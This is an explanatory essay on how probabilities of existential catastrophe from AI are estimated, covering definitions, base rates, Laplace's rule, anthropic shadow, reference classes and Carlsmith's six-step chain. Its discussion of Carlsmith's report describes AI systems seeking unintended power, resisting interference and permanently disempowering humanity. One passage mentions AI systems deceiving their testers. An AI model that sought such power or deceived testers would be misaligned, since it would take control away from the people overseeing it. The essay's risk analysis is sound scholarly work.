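# Estimating the probability of existential catastrophe from AI, and how it differs from estimating lesser AI harms

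## What is being estimated, and what the probability means

The probability of existential catastrophe from AI is the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Published estimates range from below 0.01%, given in 2024 by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, to 99.9% or more, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

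Such a number is usually called P(doom), after the notation of probability theory. The term seems to go back to a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum of the "rationalist" community. It remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and senior researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly of AI's dangers. It has no agreed definition. Some people mean by "doom" that everybody dies, others that humans lose control of their future, and many give no date. So although LeCun and Yampolskiy plainly disagree about AI, two people who say 5% and 10% may differ only in what they mean by "doom" or in the period they have in mind.

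### Existential catastrophe and recoverable harm

Most careful estimates of the probability use a concept from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord later defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The catastrophe is the event and the risk is the chance that it happens, but writers often confuse the two. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives the example of a biosecurity paper in which a pandemic has one chance in ten thousand of "causing an existential risk", which literally means a chance of causing a chance of catastrophe.

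An existential catastrophe is an event or process that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold for "most" vague but requires that very little of the potential remain, so a future that was permanently a fifth worse than it could have been would not be an existential catastrophe.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts these catastrophes by their permanent outcome: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is stuck in a terrible form. In discussions of AI, the terrible form is usually permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but AI systems, or a regime that AI keeps in power, decide everything that matters, and nobody can take the power back. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list permanent disempowerment by AI systems alongside extinction and a totalitarian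 regime that cannot be removed.

Collapse without recovery needs more explaining. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, thinks we might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, so anyone who gives permanent collapse a sizeable probability needs to explain what would prevent recovery. He suggests that the obstacle could be the loss of a critical resource, an irreversible decline of the human gene pool, or the discovery of a way for tiny groups to destroy civilisation, using knowledge that nobody could erase.

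Every other harm is a recoverable harm, meaning one after which humanity regains its former prospects. Examples include a cyberattack that cuts a country's electricity for a month, and even a war started by AI that killed a billion people, provided that the survivors got back to where humanity had been heading. A setback is a recoverable harm large enough to delay civilisation's progress by years or more. Bostrom calls a delay of even several million years "brief" compared with what might follow it, so a harm could delay progress that long and still count as recoverable in his view. Smaller harms may also accumulate into a permanent loss without any single disaster, which is why the definition of existential catastrophe includes processes as well as events.

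Extinction is a matter of fact, but whether a surviving civilisation counts as ruined depends on one's values, and Bostrom accepts that the concept of existential catastrophe is partly evaluative. This matters for AI. He describes a future in which machines without consciousness replace biological minds, leaving a rich and capable civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that if the successors were both intelligent and sentient, their replacing humans need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. So two people could foresee exactly the same events and still report very different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

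*Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, argues that defining existential risk by lost value ties the subject to one group's values, and proposes studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from their ethics. This works well for extinction but less well for disempowerment, because without a value judgement it is hard to distinguish a disempowered humanity from one that has delegated routine work. Many authors avoid the problem by using "existential risk" to mean only extinction, as IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* notes. This usage excludes outcomes that make up much of the total risk in some people's estimates.

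### Why permanence divides the two kinds

Defining existential catastrophe by permanence needs a defence, because deaths are far easier to count than lost prospects. The usual defence comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he considered the difference between the two wars much greater. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so the deaths of the last 1% would prevent nearly all of the history that civilisation could otherwise have.

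The argument relies on the value of people who do not exist yet, which not everybody accepts. Greaves notes that on some theories of population ethics, it is unclear how bad an early extinction would be. That dispute affects how much an existential catastrophe matters but not how probable it is, at least for extinction. An estimator can accept the boundary without accepting Parfit's ranking.

A high death toll alone does not make a disaster existential. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about *The Precipice* (2020), Ord recalled that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe and perhaps one in ten worldwide, and that civilisation did not collapse. Bostrom thinks humanity could endure even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, though he calls it extremely horrible.

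An existential catastrophe also need not kill many people. Ord argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, then merely locking in that state, for example by irrevocably giving up further technology, would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may harm the child for life.

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a case that separates extinction from the loss of humanity's future. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everybody dies. Judged by deaths, this is a volcanic disaster, but humanity lost its future when the regime took hold. If AI had run the surveillance, a count of extinctions would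 miss its role.

Nobody can observe whether a catastrophe is permanent when it begins. Greaves imagines a worldwide totalitarian takeover, achieved with AI, that looks highly likely to last, though an observer shortly afterwards could not be certain that it would. If the regime turned out to be short-lived, the takeover would never have been an existential catastrophe under a definition based on the value actually lost. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Under their definition, the takeover counts from the first day. If the hope of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe.

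The choice between these definitions changes the estimate even when the person's beliefs stay the same. Suppose someone gives such a takeover a 10% probability and thinks that, if it happened, humanity would have a 20% chance of escaping and recovering fully. If only a takeover that lasts forever counts, the probability of existential catastrophe by this route is 80% of 10%, or 8%. If losing four-fifths of the expected value is enough, the probability is the full 10%.

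### What a probability can mean here

An insurer's probability of a house fire is the observed number of fires per house per year. Observed frequencies can also give probabilities for rare natural events that have left a long physical record. For example, Bostrom cites an estimate that an object at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or about a 1 in 5,000 chance per century.

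No human has lived through an asteroid or comet impact large enough to threaten humanity, so we can't use past frequencies to estimate how likely one is to kill everybody. Scientists can instead use a physical model, combining the distribution of impacts with calculations of what a body of a given size would do. Ord puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet within a hundred years at about one in a million. Even with a physical model, someone has to judge how far to trust it.

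Neither method can give the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Such a catastrophe has not happened, humanity could hardly observe enough of them to calculate a frequency, and no one has equations for the joint behaviour of AI systems, companies and governments that would yield a rate. The probability is therefore a credence, a measure of how strongly someone believes a claim. Frequencies and models can still inform it. For example, researchers can count how often AI systems deceive their testers, and the count may reasonably change a person's credence, but inferring the probability of catastrophe from it requires judgement.

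Some small AI harms are easier to estimate because there are recorded cases to count. Grey and Segerie cite the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did.

Bostrom defines the relevant credence as the one "an ideally reasonable observer" should have, given the evidence available at the time. Such a credence can be sound even if the event was never possible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people were concerned that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but given what was known then, there was still a risk, and people had to decide on that basis. A later discovery can therefore change the probability without showing that the earlier estimate was careless.

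Some people who publish estimates admit that their numbers fall short of this ideal. Aird (2020) compiled a database of estimates that includes one from Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). Christiano estimates that the risk of misalignment reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, but adds that "it's kind of a random number" and that he would give different numbers if asked again. James Fodor estimates a 0.05% risk from unaligned AI over a century. He doubts that anyone has enough information to make sensible estimates, and says he gives the figure largely to show how much he disagrees with Ord's 10%.

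Fodor's reason is a fair account of what such a number can do. It makes a disagreement visible and lets readers check whether someone's estimates are consistent. For example, nobody can consistently give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe, because existential catastrophe includes extinction. This check constrains an estimate less than a record of past fires constrains an estimate of fire risk. Bostrom is right that being hard to quantify does not make a risk negligible, but it does not make the risk large either.

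A credence also depends on whose opinions went into it. Hinton said in 2024 that his own reasoning gave him more than 50%, but that he came down to 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. In Aird's database, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah labels his figure of about 5% as his opinion before adjusting for what others think. Forecasters can honestly report either kind of estimate, but averaging the two kinds together is a mistake because the adjusted estimates already include other people's views.

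### The four parts of an answerable question

Aird warns that it is often hard to tell what an estimator is estimating. His entries on AI, for example, cover extinction, existential catastrophe, "extremely bad" long-run effects and lost expected value, over periods that range from decades to no stated limit. A question is answerable only if it specifies the outcome, what counts as caused by AI, the period and the assumed conditions.

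The choice of outcome affects the estimate most. In 2023, Christiano published several figures together, including about 50% that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% for an AI takeover. Either could have been reported as his P(doom).

An estimate of AI risk has to specify which causal routes from AI to catastrophe it counts. Grey and Segerie divide AI risks into misuse by people, misalignment of the systems, and systemic effects that no one intended. Fodor's 0.05% covers only unaligned AI and, as Aird remarks, leaves out misuse. Someone who worries mainly about an engineered pandemic could therefore accept his figure and still expect far more harm from AI than he does. Counting every causal route, however indirect, would be too broad. Greaves gives the example of a person who helps somebody across the road and thereby, through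 an untraceable chain of effects, causes a totalitarian takeover a century later. She considers requiring the causal chain to be reasonably robust or predictable. A workable question about AI needs some rule of that sort, because otherwise AI would count as a cause of every war after about 2030.

Estimates also cover different periods. Ord's 10% for unaligned AI runs to 2120, other estimates run to 2100, and many have no end date. Converting between periods requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. The database assumes the same risk every year. If *P* is the probability over *n* years, the yearly probability is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*), which turns Ord's total of 17% for all existential risks over a century into 0.19% a year. A constant rate is reasonable for asteroids, but the danger from AI may be concentrated around the years in which it first becomes powerful, so the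 yearly figure could be far too low for some decades and too high for others. It also matters which event has to fall within the period. Ord dates a catastrophe by the point of no return, so a lock-in in 2090 that ended humanity in 2300 would count towards his estimate.

People who give a probability of AI catastrophe leave out its conditions more often than any other part. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, said in a 2014 interview that humanity had about a two-thirds chance of surviving AI, then changed this to 50% for an AI that was actually superintelligent and 60% for AI in general. These are conditional probabilities, the probability of one thing given that another is true, and Armstrong's answer depended on the kind of AI he had in mind.

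Another common condition is that nobody adopts new safeguards. To use invented figures again, someone might put the probability of existential catastrophe at 30% without new safeguards and 5% with them, and think it 80% likely that they will be adopted. The unconditional probability is then 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%. The same person could say "30% if we carry on like this" as a warning or "10%" as a forecast. If the warning led people to adopt the safeguards, a century without catastrophe would not refute the 30% estimate, because that estimate assumed no new safeguards.

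Estimates of recoverable harms need the same four parts. Someone estimating how much fraud AI will cause next year has to define fraud, attribute some of it to AI, and assume something about the banks' defences. The outcome is easier to establish, because money can be counted and nobody has to show that the loss is permanent. Attribution may well be harder, since most of the fraud would look like fraud that happened before AI.

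### Thresholds, and one set of beliefs with three answers

Forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity (currently over 800 million people) within five years, and they treat humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people are left. Population figures could settle whether either had happened. Usage elsewhere is looser. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it *affects* about 10% of the world's people and humanity can recover, so mass unemployment could qualify even if nobody died.

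Neither count measures existential catastrophe. Humanity might be permanently disempowered with few deaths or none. If a million survivors farmed by hand for the rest of time, humanity would have lost most of its potential but would still be far above the extinction threshold. A global catastrophe may be existential or recoverable, and the five-year count ends before anyone knows whether the survivors will rebuild.

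A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. A person has fixed beliefs about what AI will cause by 2100: a 1% chance of extinction, 6% of permanent disempowerment, 1% of collapse without recovery, and 4% of a global catastrophe from which humanity recovers. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, and the remaining 88% covers everything milder. In this example, extinction would take at most five years, while disempowerment and collapse would each kill fewer than 10% of people in any five-year span. Three interviewers ask for this person's P(doom), each with a different event in mind.

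| Outcome | Credence | Human extinction | Existential catastrophe | More than 10% dead within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 6% | – | 6% | – |
| Collapse without recovery | 1% | – | 1% | – |
| Recoverable global catastrophe | 4% | – | – | 4% |
| **Answer** | | **1%** | **8%** | **5%** |

All three answers are truthful. They differ partly because of the assumption about deaths, which is optimistic for collapse, since the collapse of civilisation would probably kill a great many people. If collapse killed more than 10% quickly, the answer about deaths would rise to 6%. If disempowerment did so too, it would rise to 12%.

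An existential catastrophe need not be a global catastrophe, so it can be the more likely of the two. With these beliefs its probability is 8%, against 5% for global catastrophe, because most of what the person fears would be permanent but not especially deadly. A second person might put 5% on a rapid extinction and nothing on the other three outcomes. Both people would then give a 5% probability of deaths above 10%, although the second thinks extinction is five times as likely as the first does.

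## Looking for a base rate

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. To estimate the probability that a driver will crash next year, an insurer counts last year's crashes among similar drivers, then adjusts for whatever is unusual about this one. The count for existential catastrophe from AI is zero. So far it is also zero for the largest recoverable harms, such as a global catastrophe or a setback to civilisation of several years.

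Dividing the number of past existential catastrophes from AI, which is zero, by the number of past cases gives a probability of zero, which is not a useful forecast. The same method would have put the probability of a nuclear attack on a city at zero until August 1945.

### What a count of zero can support

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a remedy in the 18th century, while considering the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. His rule of succession puts the probability of an event on the next trial at (events + 1) / (trials + 2). It follows from assuming that, before any trials, every value of the underlying probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The rule is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without. These hardly matter when there is plenty of data. For example, 300 crashes among 10,000 drivers gives 3.01%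 instead of 3%. But when the record contains no events, the numerator comes entirely from the imaginary event.

Statisticians can also calculate an upper bound on the probability of an event that has not yet happened. If the event has probability *p* on each trial, the probability of *n* trials in a row without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If the true probability were higher, *n* trials without the event would occur less than 5% of the time. The true probability may be far below this bound.

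Both formulas need a number of trials. One option is to count the roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, that humanity has survived. Laplace's rule then gives 1/3,002, or about 0.03% a century, with an upper bound of 0.1% a century. But humanity spent nearly all of that time without AI, so another option is to count only the four years since capable general-purpose systems appeared, with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Laplace's rule then gives 1/6, or about 17% a year, with an upper bound of 53%. A third option is to start with the first AI programs in the mid-1950s. To make the three comparable, the last column of the table applies Laplace's rule to the whole of the next century, adding each safe year to the record as it passes.

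| Period counted | Trials, all without catastrophe | Laplace's rule, next trial | 95% upper bound per trial | Laplace's rule, next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | 3,000 centuries | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| AI since the mid-1950s | 70 years | 1.4% | 4.2% | 58% |
| Capable general-purpose AI | 4 years | 17% | 53% | 95% |

All three people have observed no catastrophe. Their estimates for the next century range from 0.03% to 95% because they chose different periods, and they can't use the data to decide which period to choose.

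The 17% is especially doubtful because the rule gives the same figure for every event that did not happen in those four years. If seven people have not won an annual prize in the past four years, the rule gives each of them a 17% chance of winning next year. Those chances add up to 117%, but the total cannot exceed 100% when the prize has only one winner.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a discussion on LessWrong, argues that the rule usually overestimates the probability of events that have never happened because it starts at 50% before any trials. A forecaster can start lower, but four years of data will barely change the estimate. Someone who starts with one imaginary catastrophe in a hundred imaginary years, or 1%, comes down only to 0.96% after four safe years. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard,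 Rowe and Fox, 2020) points out that the starting probability matters a great deal here because evidence is sparse, whereas most of science soon has enough evidence to outweigh it.

Some philosophers have tried to derive a starting probability from the "doomsday argument", which is that we are unlikely to be among the very first humans who will ever live, so humanity's future is probably not vastly longer than its past. Beard and colleagues found that different versions of the argument lead to very different estimates. In one version, humanity has less than a 2.5% chance of dying out within 5,100 years, while in another it has a 20% chance of dying out within the next century.

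When the trials are stretches of time, the answer Laplace's rule gives also depends on how finely the forecaster divides them. Four safe years give 17% for the coming year if counted in years, but about 20% if counted in months. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) offers a correction. When there are no past events, the corrected probability is the length of the forecast period divided by the combined length of the past and forecast periods, which here is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. This removes the inconsistency but doesn't help a forecaster choose between four years of past data and 300,000.

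Laplace also assumed that every trial has the same underlying probability, and no version of his rule works when that probability changes. AI systems become more capable each year, so four safe years with weaker systems are only modest evidence about stronger ones. The risk could also fall if developers learn to make their systems safer.

### The natural extinction rate

The long record of human survival is much more informative about dangers that humanity has always faced. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that record to put an upper limit on the probability of extinction from all natural causes combined. The limit covers even hazards that nobody has identified, since our ancestors had to survive those too, whereas adding up the known hazards would leave them out.

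They assumed a constant extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−μ*t*). They then calculated how likely each possible rate makes the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years, relative to a very low rate of one in 100 million a year. A rate of 1 in 14,000 a year makes that survival about a million times less likely than the low rate does, so they treat it as almost certainly too high. A rate of 1 in 87,000 makes it ten times less likely, so they think the true rate is probably lower. Using the record of the genus *Homo*, which began about two million years ago, lowers this second bound to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three rates give extinction probabilities of roughly 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

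Other evidence is consistent with these bounds. The fossil record suggests that a typical hominin species lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils, and at most about two mammal species in a million die out each year. Supervolcanoes fit least well, because eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres may recur every 17,000 years, a rate close to the most cautious bound. But these eruptions do not necessarily threaten the whole species. Toba, the largest of the past two million years, erupted 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found human communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

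These bounds don't limit the risk from AI, because they apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. We cannot learn what nuclear weapons or AI might do from 200,000 years without them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. On those odds, if just one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious bound.

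The bound does help divide a total estimate of extinction risk between natural and human causes. Anyone who puts the probability of human extinction this century at 10% can attribute at most about 0.7 percentage points to nature, and must attribute the rest to things people have made or changed.

### Whether survival biases the record

Humanity's survival so far is hard to use as evidence about the risk of extinction. No one observes their own extinction, so anyone who checks the record will find that humanity survived, whether the danger was small or large.

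Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record therefore makes deadly events look rarer than they are. The "shadow" is the set of disasters that no observer could find in their own past. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% probability of occurring in some period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Of a thousand planets in that position, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on only 50 of them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times the frequency that the inhabitants would find. The gap widens as the eruption becomes deadlier, and for events certain to kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

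The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions in their record than the true probability would suggest. But survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, since a species is more likely to last if they are. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so observers can use the frequency in their record without correcting for their own survival.

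Suppose the inhabitants of these planets don't know whether the probability of an eruption is 50% or 10%, and at first think the two equally likely. Of a thousand planets where it is 50%, 500 have inhabitants with no eruption in their past and 50 have inhabitants with one. Of a thousand planets where it is 10%, the numbers are 900 and 10. People who find no eruption should therefore favour the lower probability by 900 to 500, and people who find one should favour the higher by 50 to 10. If eruptions had never killed anyone, the odds would be the same, at 90% to 50% and 50% to 10%. The shadow appears only if the inhabitants look at percentages among inhabited planets, where 91% have had no eruption in the first case and 99% in the second. They would then conclude that finding no eruption is almost no evidence about the probability, because they ignored how many more planets still have inhabitants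 when eruptions are rare.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who has studied the Earth's history. She would still have been alive if humanity had died out, so her evidence is not subject to an anthropic shadow, and she can estimate the rate of eruptions from the record in the ordinary way. A human who knows the same history has the same evidence about eruptions, so it would be strange if the two had to reach different estimates.

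Thomas concedes that a full treatment depends on contested questions about when to match one's credence to a known chance. A defender of the anthropic shadow could insist that one's own existence never counts as evidence, but that is hard to accept. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with one of two six-chamber revolvers, one holding a single bullet and the other five, without knowing which they have. On this view, a player who survives the first shot has learned nothing about which revolver it is and should be indifferent to swapping it for the other, whereas most of us would keep the one we had.

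The bound on natural extinction holds either way. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already corrected for the possible bias by modelling how long a species takes to produce anyone able to date its fossils. In their simplest model, the correction raises the most cautious bound by no more than a fifth. They argue it is small because, if extinction were very likely, the few species that produced scientists would mostly have done so early and would find only a short record. A long record would stop being evidence against a high extinction rate only if producing scientists took an almost fixed time, with virtually no chance of happening early, which they find implausible. Thomas thinks even this small correction is a mistake, and he recovers the original bound by including all the evidence.

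This dispute matters little for AI, because four years is too short a record to support a low estimate, whether or not there is an anthropic shadow. Such a shadow could also hide only disasters that leave nobody to observe them. Permanent disempowerment and recoverable harms would both leave people who could know what had happened.

### Reference classes for AI

If AI's own record is too short, a forecaster can look for something older that resembles it, such as the extinction of species. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, a study of threatened animals, gives a background rate of two extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or 0.02%. It also reports that about 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900, equal to nearly 2% of the 29,400 species in its assessment in little more than a century. These two base rates are about a hundredfold apart, and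 the choice between them depends on whether AI would affect humans as humans have affected other animals.

Humans are also much harder to wipe out than most animals. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone across a very wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. It also predicts that further technology will produce more devastating weapons, so this advantage may shrink. Extinct species provide no base rate for disempowerment.

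Earlier technological revolutions point towards a lower risk, since none of them has ended humanity or permanently ruined its prospects. The number of trials again depends on what one chooses to count. With only farming and industry on the list, Laplace's rule gives 25% for the next revolution, and the upper bound is 78%. Adding writing, gunpowder, electricity and others until there are twenty lowers the estimate to 4.5% and the upper bound to 14%. Some of these trials are unfinished, because nuclear weapons could still cause an existential catastrophe. More fundamentally, people disagree about whether AI belongs on the list. Those who regard it as one more powerful tool find the comparison natural, while those who expect it to form plans and act on them think the comparison leaves out what worries them.

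Accidents with mass deaths are more useful for estimating recoverable harms, because there have been many of them and people went on to rebuild. But even the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, far fewer than a global catastrophe would. Researchers sometimes estimate the probability of larger disasters by assuming that deaths follow a particular mathematical distribution and extending it from small events to large ones. Beard and colleagues describe estimates of this kind for bioterrorism and influenza. The method works only if large disasters arise in the same way as small ones. That may be true of an accident in which AI disables part of a power grid, but an AI takeover would arise differently from an industrial accident.

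People who expect catastrophe often prefer to compare AI with cases in which a more capable group displaced a less capable one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably drove some other hominin species to extinction, and European colonists later destroyed or subjugated many societies. These cases are hard to turn into a frequency because the ones that come to mind mostly ended badly. A fair count would also include societies that regained their independence and animals that have flourished alongside people, such as dogs and rats. Using the comparison also means assuming much of what is in dispute, namely that AI will be more capable than humanity and will act as its rival. Humans also design and test AI systems and decide when to release them, whereas Neanderthals had no such control over *Homo sapiens*.

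The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the search for a base rate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. They object that the main uncertainties are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it, and that none of these classes bears on either. They accept that no reference class is perfect. Insurers' estimates of accident risk might differ by 20% depending on which drivers they count, and insurers can tolerate that. But Narayanan and Kapoor think AI differs so much from such cases that the past can offer only qualitative lessons, not a usable number.

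Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, is more hopeful about finding useful comparisons for unusual events. His example, which Narayanan and Kapoor quote, is the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit to past failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Each comparison fits part of the case, and together they make some estimates harder to defend than others.

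The same reasoning puts some limits on estimates for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that less capable groups permanently lost out in half of the comparable encounters. Someone who accepts this and puts existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% can give at most a 0.2% probability to AI belonging in that class. Someone else might put the risk at 99% but accept that it is at most 14% if AI is like the twenty earlier technologies. Even if this person is certain of catastrophe in every other case, they can give at most about a 1% probability to AI being like those technologies. Both people therefore need to be nearly certain about what kind of thing AI is, and it is fair to ask them why.

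This does constrain estimates, but loosely, leaving a wide range between the extremes. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies here, because the history of species or of inventions does not show how much weight a forecaster should give each class. That depends largely on whether anyone will build AI more capable than people, and whether people could then keep control of it.

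## Breaking the catastrophe into steps

A forecaster can answer those two questions separately and then multiply the probabilities. If there is a 50% chance that someone builds AI more capable than people, and a 20% chance that people lose control of it once it exists, the probability of both is 10%. The 20% is a conditional probability, so even someone who doubts that such AI will ever exist has to assume that it does when estimating it.

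A chain can have any number of steps, as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them then adds no error, but the result can still be wrong if the probabilities are poor estimates or if the catastrophe could happen without passing through every step. Risk models for cyberattacks use the same method, but researchers can measure some of the steps in a cyberattack, whereas they mostly have to rely on judgement for the steps towards an existential catastrophe.

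### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote the best-known chain for AI while at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. An AI could pursue almost any objective more effectively with more money, computers or influence, so it may have a reason to acquire them and to stop people from interfering. Carlsmith contrasts such systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

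He calls the systems he has in mind APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make plans and carry them out; and they understand, fairly accurately, what they could achieve by gaining or keeping power. Each probability below assumes that all the steps above it have happened, and the last column gives the product of the probabilities so far.

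| What happens by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become technically possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe APS systems prove much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
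| The problem grows until nearly all humans have lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the chance that people would have reason to build such systems at only 80%, because collections of specialised programs, none of them making broad plans, might do most of what people want from AI. He found the alignment step harder to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power in any circumstances, but a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many faulty systems first. His estimate for serious damage was 65%, allowing for smaller accidents that would probably come earlier and make people more cautious. He gave the next step, the end of human control, only 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six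 times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from that.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six steps. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but did not publish new values for the steps in the report. Readers can substitute their own values. Someone who is certain that APS systems will arrive by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the product from 5.1% to 7.9%.

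Modest changes to every step make a large difference to the total. Subtracting ten percentage points from each step gives a total of 1.6%, and adding ten to each, with the last capped at 100%, gives about 13%. That is about an eightfold difference, yet hardly anyone could say with confidence that a step deserves 65% rather than 55% or 75%. A ten-point change matters more when the step's probability is low. Reducing the alignment step from 40% to 30% cuts the total by a quarter, but reducing the final step from 95% to 85% cuts it by only about a tenth. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

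Because the results are this unstable, the chain is more useful for finding where people disagree. In a three-step version, Carlsmith gave 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to the alignment step, and 20% to misaligned systems then disempowering humanity on a catastrophic scale. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of AI catastrophe, gave the same steps 85%, 95% and 95% in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Multiplied together, his estimates give 77%, about 17 times Carlsmith's figure.

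Very little of this gap comes from when they expect AI to arrive, where their probabilities differ by a factor of only 1.3. They differ by a factor of 2.7 on alignment and by nearly five on whether misaligned systems would disempower humanity. Part of that last disagreement is about "warning shots", accidents serious enough to make people act. Soares thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so there may be no warning. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. His example is the coronavirus pandemic, which he says cost some $10 trillion but would not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

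Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly persuasive, but pointed to the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He expected research bans and intense international cooperation if an AI killed 50 million people and the world had to turn off the internet to stop it. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but thought it very unlikely that an AI would be capable of that much and no more. Their overall estimates, 5% and 77%, don't show where they agreed and disagreed on this step.

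### Whether more steps mean a lower answer

Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, had named the problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which made his overall chance at most 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

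Arbital accepts that this does not prove 2% was a bad forecast in August. Silver could have given each of the first four stages about 40% and the last two a combined 75%, and still reached 2%. He more likely went wrong on the later stages. To judge those, he had to imagine Trump after winning the early contests, when he would obviously be a stronger candidate than he seemed in August.

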